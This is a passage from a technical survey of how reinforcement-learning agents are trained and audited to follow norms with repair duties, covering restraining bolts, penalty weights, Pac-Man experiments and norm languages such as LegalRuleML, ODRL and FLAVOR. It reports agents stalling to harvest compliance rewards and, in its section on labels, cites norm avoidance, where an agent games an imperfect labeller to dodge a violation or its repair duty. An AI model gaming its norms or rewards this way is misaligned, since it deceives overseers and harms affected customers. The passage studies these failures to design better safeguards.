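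The correction only breaks ties. Neufeld proves that the policy minimises the expected discounted number of steps with a violation, but a step counts once however many norms the agent violates in it. If handing over the goods took two steps in the dangerous area and fighting took one, the merchant would fight. When outcomes depend on chance, the learned norm values may not tie exactly even if the true values do.

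In a version with four dangerous areas, the merchant entered the second one voluntarily, because avoiding it would have meant crossing two others. This choice is sensible if violations are interchangeable, but less so if each one wrongs a different person. The count also gives every norm equal weight, and the logic cannot express deadlines such as midnight. Neufeld leaves weights and temporal obligations to future work. Graded penalties could also make the merchant negotiate, but the paper warns that their effects are hard to predict in complex environments.

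Counting needs no extra calls to the prover. To avoid calling the prover at every step, Neufeld calculates the counts in advance for every combination of relevant facts and actions and stores them in a table. This took 484 milliseconds for the merchant and cut the time for 3,000 training games from 4,542 milliseconds to 21 milliseconds. However, like a full ranking of situations, the table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no fact.

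Neither a count nor a place in a ranking identifies the violated norm. The paper suggests running the supervisor again after each violation to produce a full report.

### Reading obligations off a reward function

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas work in the reverse direction, deriving an agent's obligations from its best policies. They use a version of stit logic that ranks an agent's choices by expected value. Under this logic, the agent in Horty's five-dollar bet example ought to bet if its chance of winning is above one half. More generally, an agent ought to see to it that p if p holds whenever it follows a best policy. The statement p can include a probability, as in "the drone avoids the playground with probability at least 0.75".

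To check an obligation that p, the program calculates the best policy, deletes every move that the policy doesn't make, and uses a model checker to test whether p is true in the remaining model. This took 21 to 25 seconds for the reported obligations on a model with 50,000 states.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example is a drone that carries hazardous material across a grid to a hospital. It gets 10 points at the hospital and −1 everywhere else. Because of the wind, each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. To test a contrary-to-duty obligation, they put a high reward on a checkpoint, so that the drone ought to reach it at the next step with probability at least 0.7. If the drone slips north towards the playground instead, it ought to return to its starting point with probability at least 0.6 and try again. They forced the drone north and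 verified that the second obligation held from there.

This shows how to check what an agent ought to do after something goes wrong, but reveals little about repair. The slip does not strictly violate the first obligation, because the drone chose a move with a 70% chance of success. Any intended move succeeds with probability 0.7, so the 0.6 threshold adds little, and the second obligation mostly means that going back is the drone's best move. An MDP does not account for how an agent reached its current state, so the drone would have the same obligation if it had gone north lawfully. In this framework, an agent could have a duty to apologise only if the state recorded that it had done something wrong.

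In another test, the drone could cross the playground if it first visited the checkpoint for a safety inspection. Its policy had no memory and allowed only one action at each location, so the drone couldn't switch to the shorter route after the inspection. Visiting the checkpoint had an expected utility below 40, compared with just under 120 for avoiding the playground.

### Improving a policy under a constraint

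The drone's best policy has an expected utility of 142 but avoids the playground with a probability below the required 0.75. Under the logic's definition, the drone therefore has no obligation to avoid it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat avoidance as a requirement from the designers and modify the policy to meet it. Their most successful method raises the probability of avoidance when it is below 0.75 and otherwise raises the expected reward. The probability settled around 0.75, with an expected utility of almost 120.

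The algorithm in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) starts from a policy that already satisfies the constraint. It goes through the states one by one and changes an action only if the new one increases utility and keeps the probability of satisfying the constraint high enough. Makarova and Abbas prove that it reaches a policy that no single permitted change can improve.

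The policy the algorithm finds can still be far from the best one. In a model with only six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a utility of 26.03, while the best policy that satisfied the constraint had a utility of 78.71. Occasional random changes helped it move past such policies, but on a second task in the same model, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

The algorithm also allows any action in states where the agent can no longer satisfy the constraint, so it doesn't require the agent to repair a violation. Suppose a customer-service agent should finish its shift without disclosing a record. Once it has disclosed one, it may do whatever earns the most reward. To require repair, the designer would need to add a constraint for those states.

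### Written norms and implied duties

The supervisor checks whether an agent complies with norms that people wrote. If they forgot to include a duty to tell the customer about a disclosure, an agent that stays silent after one passes the check. But anyone can read the norms and notice the omission.

Obligations derived from rewards reflect what the reward function favors, which may not be good behavior. Suppose a company rewards its agent only for answering questions. After a disclosure, the agent earns the most reward by answering the next question, so the model checker would report that the agent ought to do this. This result can show a designer that the reward function is wrong, but it is not evidence that the agent behaves well.

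Makarova and Abbas discuss why the reward function is a poor place for norms. It is easy to reward a home-care robot for finishing its tasks quickly, but much harder to devise a reward that also reflects the expectation that breakfast usually follows the shower and medication follows breakfast, except on fasting days. They also notice a circularity, because obligations in their logic come from maximising utility, but deciding which courses of events deserve high utility may require a logical statement of what ought to happen. Their algorithm therefore takes the norm as a formula that someone has written and uses the reward only for the agent's mission.

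## Training agents with a separate penalty for each violation

Makarova and Abbas keep norms out of the agent's reward. Other researchers include them, but without writing the reward function by hand. The designer writes each norm as a temporal formula and assigns it a number, and a program works out during training when the agent should receive that number.

### An automaton beside the environment

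De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, introduced this technique and named it after a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. A restraining bolt is a set of formulas about finite traces, each with its own reward. A program translates every formula into an automaton, which then runs beside the environment. At each step of training:

1. The agent acts and receives its ordinary reward.
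2. The bolt checks which basic statements are now true, and each automaton moves to its next state.
3. If an automaton is in an accepting state, its formula is true of the trace so far, and the bolt adds that formula's reward.

The agent also observes which state each automaton is in. For example, the violation specification for the duty to tell a customer about a disclosure before midnight needs an automaton with three states:

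| State | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | No notice is outstanding | A disclosure changes it to "pending" |
| Pending | The agent has disclosed a record and not told the customer | A notice changes it to "clear", midnight to "violated" |
| Violated | Midnight came before the notice | Nothing, unless the designer adds a reset |

Taking the automaton's state as an extra input gives the agent the memory that the drone carrying hazardous material lacked, so it can behave differently at 5 pm depending on whether a notice is outstanding. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, argues that law-abiding agents need such a memory because most types of law depend to some extent on sequences of states and actions. An automaton stores only as much of the past as its formula requires.

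The bolt can also use facts that the agent never observes. In the arcade game Breakout, an agent that observed only its paddle and the ball learned to clear the columns of bricks from left to right, because a bolt that tracked the bricks rewarded it for doing so. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can still find the best policy for the total reward if the agent learns over its own states combined with those of the automata, even without a model of how the two sets of facts are related.

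Their other examples are a children's robot game and a simulated cocktail party, where a robot should serve every guest one drink and one snack and give no alcohol to minors. They chose training times long enough that the agent always found a policy consistent with the formulas, so the examples show that the technique can work but not how reliably. They also did not cover how to choose the size of the extra rewards, which turned out to be the hard part for norms.

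### Why rewarding compliance backfires

The formula for complying with a conditional norm is true as long as nobody violates the norm, even if the norm never applies. A bolt that rewards compliance therefore rewards the agent at every step for doing nothing wrong. When Neufeld and colleagues tried this, their agents prolonged their runs to collect more reward and got stuck in cycles.

Their 2024 paper shows why with a small map for the travelling merchant, which has one dangerous area, one tree and one rock. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. A norm forbids taking wood from the tree, and the bolt pays r points for every step in which the merchant doesn't do so. The merchant starts in the dangerous area, and the paper compares three policies, where γ is the discount factor:

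| Policy | Points for the task | Steps with a payment of r |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the ore and sell it | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | 10 |
| Take the ore and the wood and sell both | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | 9 |
| Stay in the dangerous area until the run ends | −50γ¹⁵ | 15 |

The designer wants the first policy. It beats the second only if r exceeds 50 + 100γ⁶, since otherwise the wood is worth more than the payment the merchant loses by taking it. It beats the third only if the task is worth more than five extra payments, which puts an upper limit on r. When γ is 0.9, a typical value, r would have to be both above 103.1 and below 60.0, which is impossible.

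The formulas give these total values for three choices of r:

| r | Ore only | Ore and wood | Stay in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401 | 436 | 387 |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | 625 |
| 110 | 792 | 787 | 863 |

The merchant agent still takes the wood if the reward for leaving trees alone is small, but if the reward is larger, the agent stalls among the bandits and keeps collecting it.

A different discount factor would solve this particular case. With γ = 0.8, the first policy would be the best of the three for any r between 76.2 and 123.3. But as the paper points out, the designer may have already tuned γ for the agent's main task, and so may not be free to change it.

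Another option is to reward compliance only once, at the end of a run, which De Giacomo and colleagues' formulas can express. The merchant would then have no reason to stall. However, it would lose the whole reward at its first violation and nothing more for later ones, so a merchant that had to cross one dangerous area would have no reason to avoid the next.

### Penalties for violations

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the technique. In a normative restraining bolt, each automaton tracks the violation specification of one norm, and the agent pays a penalty when the automaton accepts:

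reward for a step = task reward − penalties for the norms violated in that step

Penalizing violations follows Anderson's reduction of obligation to a sanction, except that each norm has its own sanction. The automaton resets after a violation, so the agent is penalized for new violations but not repeatedly for an old one. An agent gains nothing by prolonging a run in which no norm applies.

The merchant's two norms show how this handles repair. It must avoid dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5, and if bandits attack it in one, it must hand over its goods, with a penalty of 120 for doing anything else. For a single step in a dangerous area during an attack, the penalties are:

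| What the merchant does | For being in danger | For keeping the goods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over its goods | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Fights | 5 | 120 | 125 |

The merchant incurs a penalty of 5 whether or not it repairs the violation, so the other penalty determines what it does next. Violating the ban no longer hides the difference between repairing and not repairing, as it did when the two norms shared one formula.

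The trained merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second. The environment required the merchant to keep moving toward the market, which forced it through the first area. The experiment therefore tests how the merchant responds to an unavoidable violation and whether it still obeys the ban afterwards. Without the reset, the first violation would have used up the penalty for being in danger, and the merchant would have entered the second area too.

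An exception refunds the points that a penalty takes away. In another test, the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood from a tree but got them back if it wasn't carrying any wood at the time. It took wood exactly once. This approach depends on every refund matching a penalty. If someone wrote an exception that covered more than the ban did, the agent would earn 100 points for something that was never forbidden, and would presumably do it as often as possible.

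In the 2024 paper, the merchant also had to reach the market by sunset. With a penalty of 50 for missing this deadline, it took a shorter and less profitable route. The researchers found all these penalties by trial and error.

### Computing the penalties

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues replaced the trial and error with a calculation. Their ordered normative restraining bolt treats each norm as a separate objective. The agent learns one set of Q-values for its task and one for each norm, where every violation of the norm counts as −1. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

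Q(s,a) + r₁Q₁(s,a) + … + rₙQₙ(s,a)

Q is the value for the task, Q₁ to Qₙ are the values for the n norms, and the weights r₁ to rₙ serve as the penalties. Since each norm has its own Q-values, a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. The other weights may need recalculating, but the part that takes the most computation doesn't have to be repeated. In one test, the permission to take wood came into force only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone and took wood from the second.

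Instead of choosing weights, the designer ranks the norms. The target is the policy that minimises violations of the most important norm, then, among the policies that do this equally well, minimises violations of the next one, and so on. The agent's task comes last. A program finds the weights in two stages:

1. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration calculates the values of all the policies that would be best under some choice of weights.
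2. A linear program finds the smallest weights that make the target policy better than every other policy on this list.

The paper proves that an agent following the best policy under these weights respects the ranking. This guarantee is stronger than the one for the merchant trained with a theorem prover, because every violation in a step counts.

The guarantee concerns discounted violations, though. If γ is 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count as 0.96 of a violation today, so the agent would choose those two over one today.

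The program found minimum weights of 2.9 and 67.7 for the merchant's two norms about danger and handing over goods, compared with the earlier 5 and 120. The merchant behaved as before. The ranking made no difference because the two norms don't conflict.

A second pair of norms did compete. The merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas, but every route to the market led through one. When only the ban on dangerous areas applied, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area to arrive on time but avoided the second, even though the route through the second had more resources.

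Computing the weights for this pair took about 2.5 hours and just under 256 GB of memory, which is a lot for two norms on a small map. The list of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each new norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton.

### What the weights measure

The merchant's penalty for keeping the goods is more than 20 times its penalty for entering a dangerous area. Each weight is only as large as it has to be to outweigh what the agent would gain from the violation. A merchant that hands over its goods loses everything it could have sold, so it takes a large penalty to make it do so. The weights don't measure how serious a violation is, so the difference doesn't mean that failing to repair is far worse than the original wrong.

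The weights of the two competing norms confirm this. Reaching the market by sunset has priority over avoiding danger, but its weight is 15.5, compared with 57.5 for avoiding danger.

The weight for avoiding danger also differs between the two pairs, at 57.5 in one and 2.9 in the other. The merchant had to keep moving toward the market in only one of the settings, but much of the difference is probably because a merchant that must surrender its goods to bandits already has a good reason to avoid them, so the repair duty provides most of the deterrence against the original violation.

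With other rewards, the penalty for violating the primary duty can have to be larger than the penalty for violating the reparational one. In the hospital example, preventing the disclosure takes a penalty above 17, while a penalty just above 3 is enough to make the agent send the notice.

An agent's total penalty is not a reliable measure of how badly it behaved. The merchant's total, for example, includes a penalty for being in a dangerous area that it was forced to cross. Ashton notes that many laws forbid causing a state of affairs rather than the state itself, but the formula for "in a dangerous area" doesn't make this distinction. Every policy incurs the unavoidable penalty, so it doesn't affect what the merchant learns, but it would be misleading in a report on the merchant's conduct.

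The right weights also depend on the rewards for the task. If ore became twice as valuable and the designer retrained the merchant with the old weights, it might fight.

### Pac-Man with neural networks

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues combined normative restraining bolts with two methods that use neural networks instead of a table of Q-values. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the Q-values with a network. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts a policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. In both cases, the network receives the automata's states along with information about the game.

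The test environment was another Pac-Man maze, this time with 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two of the pellets that make ghosts edible. The study combined four norms in various ways:

- Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- As an exception, it may eat the blue ghost.
- It must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- If it eats a ghost, it must stop for a turn.

The last of these is the contrary-to-duty obligation. The researchers tested it together with two conflicting norms, the ban on eating ghosts and the duty to eat one early. Pac-Man therefore had to violate one of the two in every game, which usually triggered the obligation to stop.

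Computing exact weights would have been infeasible in this environment, so the researchers searched for good ones. For each set of norms, an optimisation program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. For every combination, it trained five policies, ran each for 1,000 games and scored the results. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core, so a search that trained every policy for that long would have needed about 2,500 hours of processor time.

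The researchers then used the chosen penalties to train 20 new policies for each set of norms and each algorithm, and ran each policy for 10,000 games. Using new policies matters, because the best result from a search tends to be partly luck. The table gives the average number of violations per game, with DQN before the slash and PPO after it:

| Norms in training | Eats a forbidden ghost | Eats no ghost by 100 points | Doesn't stop after eating | Games won |
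|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3.71 / 3.64 | 0.65 / 0.73 | 3.43 / 3.39 | 84% / 85% |
| Ban | 0.009 / 0.005 | | | 93% / 89% |
| Ban, except the blue ghost | 0.053 / 0.024 | | | 90% / 88% |
| Eat early | | 0.12 / 0.06 | | 82% / 83% |
| Ban, eat early | 0.09 / 1.03 | 0.41 / 0.04 | | 18% / 82% |
| Ban, except the blue ghost, eat early | 0.21 / 0.40 | 0.17 / 0.05 | | 89% / 86% |
| Ban, eat early, stop after eating | 0.86 / 1.10 | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0 / 0.003 | 77% / 90% |

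Only the orange ghost counts in the two rows with an exception, so their baseline is lower than the table's first figure. Without norms, the agents ate the orange ghost about 1.8 times per game.

Under the plain ban, violations fell to 0.24% of the baseline with DQN and 0.13% with PPO. The average score also fell, from about 1,490 to between 839 and 869, mostly because the agents no longer earned points for eating ghosts. When the ban had an exception for the blue ghost, the DQN agents ate it as often as before, but the PPO agents ate it much less. The researchers think PPO had trouble using the information it received to tell the ghosts apart.

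The results for stopping are the most relevant to repair. Without norms, the agents failed to stop after about 93% of the ghosts they ate. After training, the DQN agents always stopped, and the PPO agents failed to stop after about 0.3% of ghosts. This is good evidence that an agent can learn a secondary duty in a game with chance events and many states. But stopping for a turn isn't a real repair, and Pac-Man loses only about a point by doing it, whereas the merchant lost its goods.

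The row for the ban and the duty to eat early shows that penalties chosen with one learning algorithm may not work with another. The researchers used PPO to search for the penalties, then trained DQN agents with the same ones. The PPO agents ate about one ghost per game, as the designers intended. The DQN agents mostly avoided ghosts. They broke the duty to eat one, which was the more important norm, in 41% of games and won only 18%.

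The penalties were also much larger than necessary. For the plain ban, the search set a penalty of 1,637 points for a ghost worth 200. Violations had already levelled off at penalties of that size, so many others would have worked about as well. Running the same search for the merchant produced different weights from the 2025 calculation but the same behaviour.

They compared their results with two other methods, for the ban with and without the exception. Those methods plan with an abstract model of the environment, which restraining bolts don't need. For the plain ban, the other methods had 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game, several times more than either PPO or DQN with a restraining bolt. With the exception, they had 0.03 and 0.05, about the same as PPO and DQN.

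Some agents learned from images of the game instead of prepared information. They violated the ban only 0.0009 times per game on average, but training failed for the sets of norms that combined the ban with the duty to eat early. The researchers attribute this failure to the delayed penalty, since Pac-Man is penalized for not eating a ghost only when its score reaches 100, long after it passed up the chance.

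Delay would be an even bigger problem for the duty to tell a customer by midnight. If the agent acts every five minutes, midnight is 108 steps after a disclosure at 3 pm. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 100 at midnight is worth about 0.001 at 3 pm, so it would hardly affect the decision to disclose. With 0.999, the value De Giacomo and colleagues used, the penalty is worth about 90.

### Why the researchers gave up strict priority

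The 2025 method ranks norms strictly, so no improvement on a lower norm can justify any increase in violations of a higher one. This causes problems when outcomes depend on chance. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying parked carries none, so the car stays in the garage regardless of what its passenger wants. Similarly, a customer-service agent that ranks the ban on disclosure first would never answer a question if every answer might accidentally reveal something.

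The 2026 search therefore scores each policy with a formula that permits trade-offs. The agent's average game score, as a share of the maximum, has a weight of 1. Compliance with each norm, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a weight of b for norms of the lowest rank, b² for the next rank, and so on. Two norms can share a rank. A very large b makes the order of priority almost strict, while a b close to 1 weights everything almost equally. The researchers set b to 10.

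They examined this choice using the norms that required Pac-Man to eat a ghost early but allowed him to eat only the blue one. When b increased, violations of the higher-ranked duty to eat early fell slightly, but violations of the ban on eating the orange ghost rose greatly. This supports their choice, at least in this game.

The disadvantage is that the designer now has to decide how many violations of one norm are worth one violation of another. Choosing b is therefore a moral decision as well as a technical one. The agent may tell fewer customers about disclosures in order to answer more questions if that lowers its total penalty, which it would never do under strict priority.

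### Labels, prices and records

All these tests ran in simulations where a function written by the researchers specified which statements were true at each step. A program can easily determine whether Pac-Man has eaten a ghost. For an agent that writes messages, a program would have to recognise from the text whether the agent has disclosed a record. The 2026 paper warns that wrong labels would cause undeserved or missing penalties, which could slow learning and worsen the resulting policy.

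A systematic error could do more damage than a random one. If the labelling program recognised customers' names but not descriptions of them, an agent that gained from disclosures could learn to describe customers without naming them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies a related problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms, much as agents sometimes exploit flaws in a reward function. Agents could game repair duties this way, because an agent that can avoid triggering the duty to tell the customer doesn't have to fulfil it.

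The distinction between fines and prices applies to these penalties too. Robohub's summary of the 2025 paper describes normative restraining bolts as guaranteeing that violations carry "tangible penalties". That doesn't guarantee compliance, because an agent that maximises its total reward will violate a norm if doing so increases that total even after the penalty.

The computed weights solve this problem in the environment used to compute them, because they make each penalty large enough that a violation is not worthwhile unless a more important norm requires it. But they are the smallest weights that do so, which leaves little margin for error. Ashton points out that a simulator may not match the environment where the agent will work. If violations bring more reward there than in the simulator, an agent that continues to learn with the same penalties may start to commit them. A designer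 could add a safety margin to the weights, although the Pac-Man results show that too high a penalty for one norm can increase violations of another.

In *Built to Behave*, Tulcan (2026) objects that both kinds of normative restraining bolt permit only the violations that the norms provide for, and that norms can't anticipate every circumstance. Tulcan's alternative treats norms as expressions of human values and permits a violation when those values justify it. This might let the customer-service agent help the hospital without a written exception for emergencies, but the designer would have to make sure that a justified violation still triggers the repair.

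Finally, the agent keeps no lasting record of its violations. After the penalty for a disclosure, the automaton for the ban returns to its initial state. The automaton for the notice records the disclosure only until the agent tells the customer or midnight arrives. After that, the only trace is a lower total score, which doesn't show which norm the agent violated, when, or which customer was affected.

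A log would be easy to add, since the program already detects each violation in order to penalize it. An operator could then check what happened, but the agent would still act only on its automata's current states. To make an agent stop work after its third disclosure, for example, the company would need to add another automaton that counts disclosures and doesn't reset.

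## Norm languages with a place for repair

Each of the provers, databases and automata described so far needs norms written in its own notation. A company that wants to use the same norms for planning, training and auditing its agent would rather write them once, in a norm language that all its programs can read. Several norm languages have explicit constructs for what must happen after a violation.

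### What a program can check

"Machine-checkable" can mean four different things. For the norms about disclosing customers' records, they are:

| What the program checks | What it needs | A mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The syntax is valid | The file and a grammar | A date appears where a duty should be |
| The norms are consistent | The norms and a logic | One norm requires a notice that another forbids |
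| A plan complies | The norms, the plan and a model of what actions do | The plan includes a disclosure but no notice |
| A running system complies | The norms and a log | Midnight has passed and the agent has told nobody |

A norm language can support checks of syntax, consistency or compliance without supporting all three. A file with correct syntax can contain contradictory norms, and checking that norms are consistent doesn't show whether anyone followed them. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), a web standard for policies about digital content, defines a validator, which checks that a policy is well formed, and a separate evaluator, which determines whether the parties have done what the policy requires.

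### LegalRuleML

OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) defines an XML format for legal rules. Its "suborder list" is a written form of the chain ⊗. In the specification's example, A is obligatory, failing that B is obligatory, failing that C is forbidden, and failing that D is permitted. A permission is useful only at the end of the list, because nobody can violate it, so nothing after it would come into force.

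Laws often set out one penalty for many offences in a separate section. LegalRuleML can copy this structure by storing the penalty on its own and linking it to each norm. The disclosure norms would look roughly like this, with English in place of the formulas:

```xml
<lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="ban">
  <lrml:Prohibition> disclose a customer's record </lrml:Prohibition>
</lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>

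<lrml:PenaltyStatement key="amends">
  <lrml:SuborderList>
    <lrml:Obligation> tell the customer before midnight </lrml:Obligation>
    <lrml:Obligation> stop work and report </lrml:Obligation>
  </lrml:SuborderList>
</lrml:PenaltyStatement>

<lrml:ReparationStatement>
  <lrml:Reparation key="link">
    <lrml:appliesPenalty keyref="#amends"/>
    <lrml:toPrescriptiveStatement keyref="#ban"/>
  </lrml:Reparation>
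</lrml:ReparationStatement>
```

The format can also store details that a bare chain leaves out. The drafter can name a bearer for each duty, here the agent, and an "auxiliary party", here the customer. An override statement can give a rule about court orders priority over the ban. If it is unclear whether the agent must still tell the customer after midnight, the drafter can store both interpretations as alternatives and select one for each context. Penalties can have dates, so a program can find the one that applied at the time of the offence. In an example from the specification, statutory damages were $500 in 2000, $750 in 2006 and $1,000 in 2010.

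However, LegalRuleML is deliberately independent of any particular logic. OASIS supplies schemas for checking the syntax, but an implementer has to choose the logic that derives duties from the file and implement each type of obligation. For instance, a drafter can attach a pointer to a definition of "achievement obligation", but a program that doesn't implement that definition can't determine what counts as missing a midnight deadline.

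The word "penalty" in the example is also misleading, since telling the customer is a repair. If the operator had to cut off the agent's access, that duty would go in the same element as the duty to tell the customer. A drafter could name the operator as the one who bears it, which would at least show that the agent doesn't.

The two ways of writing a repair may not be equivalent either. In a suborder list, the next duty holds once someone has violated the earlier ones. According to the specification's glossary, a reparation link means that a sanction "may apply" after a violation. Taken literally, that wording leaves open whether the agent owes the notice automatically or only if somebody decides to demand it.

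The specification shows little sign of wide use. When OASIS put it out for public review, it had four statements of use, three from institutions where its editors worked.

### ODRL

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) began as a format for digital rights management, and people now also use it for data licences, privacy policies and access control. A policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties. It has two constructs for things that go wrong:

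- A **remedy** is a duty that applies when someone has done what a prohibition forbids.
- A **consequence** is a duty that applies when someone has not fulfilled another duty.

In shortened form, the ban on disclosure and its repair would be:

```json
"prohibition": [{
  "assigner": "company",
  "assignee": "agent",
  "target": "customer-record",
  "action": "disclose",
  "remedy": [{
    "action": "inform",
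    "informedParty": "customer",
    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "event",
      "operator": "lt",
      "rightOperand": "midnight"
    }]
  }]
}]
```

Here "lt" means "before". The company would have to define terms such as "midnight" in a profile, an extra vocabulary for a particular community or sector.

This policy can't express the third norm, to stop and report after a missed midnight deadline. ODRL doesn't allow a remedy or a consequence to have its own consequence, so a chain ends after one repair.

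Once the agent has fulfilled the remedy, the state of the prohibition becomes "not infringed". An evaluator that stores only the current state would lose the information that a violation occurred. It could not distinguish an agent that disclosed a record and then told the customer from one that disclosed nothing.

With a consequence, by contrast, the original duty remains. In one of W3C's examples, a person who fails to delete a document must pay €10 to a charity and still delete the document. While the standard was being drafted, Iannella (2017), one of its editors, asked in an online discussion whether a party would still have to perform the original duty.

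Keeping the original duty creates a problem when that duty has a deadline. If a party fails to provide data by a fixed date, the consequence might be a $100 fine, but delivering the data later cannot satisfy the original duty. W3C recommends that implementations provide some way to make the duty satisfiable again, but does not specify how.

*Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2* (July 2026) lists seven problems that Bonatti, Fornara and Harth met while trying to give the language a formal semantics. One, which matters a lot for repairs, concerns constraints on duties. Officially, a duty is fulfilled if its constraints are satisfied and someone has performed the action, but some of W3C's examples seem to treat a constraint as a condition for the duty to apply. If the agent has a duty to tell the customer, with the constraint "before midnight", the official reading requires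 it to do so before midnight. On the other reading, the duty applies only until midnight, so the agent can escape it by waiting.

The obvious way to add the third norm is to write "tell the customer" as a separate obligation, with "stop and report" as its consequence. This obligation needs a constraint so that it applies only after a disclosure. That constraint requires the unofficial reading, but the deadline requires the official one. A drafter could avoid this conflict by writing the deadline as a "refinement", which narrows the kind of action that counts.

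Two of the other problems also affect the disclosure agent:

- When a permission depends on a duty, it is unclear whether fulfilling the duty once is enough for any number of permitted acts. Registering with a website once may reasonably unlock all its pages, but pay-per-view needs a payment each time. Disclosures raise the same question, since one notice shouldn't settle several of them.
- An action that fulfils a duty may need permission under another policy. The agent might have to tell the customer by email, for example, while a separate policy forbids it to use the customer's address. ODRL has no way to specify which actions a policy governs.

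A W3C community group is drafting a description of how evaluators should behave. The draft has detailed rules for deciding whether a permission is active and whether someone has violated a prohibition. It mentions remedies and consequences but has no rules for evaluating them, and its section on the evaluator's report is unwritten. Under the draft, an obligation to pay €500 with no deadline is "not set" while nobody has paid, so it is neither fulfilled nor violated.

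Work on ODRL 3.0 has started. *ODRL Open Issues*, by Rodríguez-Doncel, Fornara and Cimmino, draws on 22 publications, 155 GitHub issues and 713 mailing list messages as evidence of what the new version should contain. W3C also planned to end its 2026 ODRL workshop with a proposal for a new working group.

### An audit language with deadlines

Unlike LegalRuleML and ODRL, Thion and Le Métayer's *FLAVOR* has only six constructs, each with an exact meaning. It is designed for checking logs after the event, which they think is often better than blocking actions in advance, because a doctor may have to open a patient's file in an emergency without permission.

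In English, the constructs are:

- do p before q
- don't do p until q
- whenever p happens, apply a rule, until q
- the first time p happens, apply a rule, unless q comes first
- follow one rule, else another
- follow both rules

The "else" construct expresses repair. The program checks the primary rule first, and if it finds a breach at some point in the log, it checks the second rule from that point on. A notice that the agent sent before disclosing the record therefore doesn't count as a repair.

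For a single record, the disclosure norms become "don't disclose the record, else tell the customer before midnight, else stop and report". The program returns one of three verdicts: satisfied, breached or pending. If the log includes an entry for midnight, the definitions give these results:

| What the agent does | Ban alone | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses nothing | Pending | Pending |
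| Discloses the record, tells the customer at 5 pm | Breached | Satisfied |
| Discloses the record, tells nobody, stops and reports | Breached | Satisfied |
| Discloses the record, tells nobody, works on | Breached | Pending |

In the last column, the agent that does nothing wrong gets the same verdict as the one that ignores every norm, because two of the norms have no end. The ban lasts forever, so the agent can never finish complying with it. The company also set no deadline for the agent to stop and report, so the agent can never be late. If the ban ends when the company deletes the record, and the agent must stop and report by 1 am, the first agent eventually gets "satisfied" and the last gets "breached".

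Thion and Le Métayer found the same gap in a sample business agreement. A customer had to pay €20,000 within two weeks of receiving some software, or 5% more if late. The late payment had no deadline, so a customer who never paid would never breach the agreement as a whole. They suggest adding a deadline for the penalty, such as half the time allowed for the original payment.

In the table, a repaired violation counts as satisfying the chain, so the language uses the compliance reading of repair. Thion and Le Métayer prove that adding an "else" to a rule never makes it stricter. To keep the violation on record, an operator can check the ban separately, as in the middle column.

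The language can handle repeated violations because "whenever" creates a new duty for each triggering event, using that event's details. If the trigger is access to a record, each record has its own ban and its own notice to the right customer. An extended version of the language lets a rule refer to earlier violations in the chain, so ignoring one sanction can lead to a stricter one.

The checker is about 400 lines of Haskell, a programming language in which the code can closely follow the formal definitions. For pending rules, it can report how much of the log is no longer needed, which is useful when the log contains personal data. The paper illustrates the norm language with the business agreement and a privacy policy, but doesn't report tests on real logs.

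Thion and Le Métayer compare their language, FLAVOR, with CL, a contract language by Cristian Prisacariu and Gerardo Schneider that can express rules about simultaneous actions. CL allows a repair only for a single duty or prohibition, while FLAVOR allows one for any rule. CL also has no variables, and Thion and Le Métayer doubt that it could easily express a rule such as "for each invoice, pay the amount on that invoice".

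### Encodings in general-purpose provers

A researcher can translate norms into the language of an existing prover instead of building a checker for a new language. In the special issue *Reasoning for Legal AI* (2019), Benzmüller, Farjami and colleagues do this for two versions of input/output logic. They translate its definitions into higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties and functions as well as individuals, and run the result in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Another article in the issue does the same for a dyadic deontic logic by Lennart Åqvist. A user can check with the prover what follows from a set of norms and whether a general principle holds in the logic.

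Benzmüller and colleagues prove that their translation is faithful, meaning that a conclusion follows in higher-order logic exactly when it follows in the original logic. The translation therefore also preserves the original's faults, such as the contradiction that Jones's norms produce in the version that reuses obligations as conditions.

Answer set programming is another option. The designer writes rules, and a solver finds the sets of statements that fit them. The planner by Shams and colleagues works this way, with each answer representing a plan. Two rules are enough for the start of the disclosure example:

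```
violated(ban, R)  :- disclosed(R), not court_order(R).
owes_notice(C, R) :- violated(ban, R), customer(C, R).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and "not" means that the program can't derive the statement. If the agent discloses record R, the program derives both the violation and a duty to notify customer C, unless there is a court order. Notifying the customer doesn't remove the violation.

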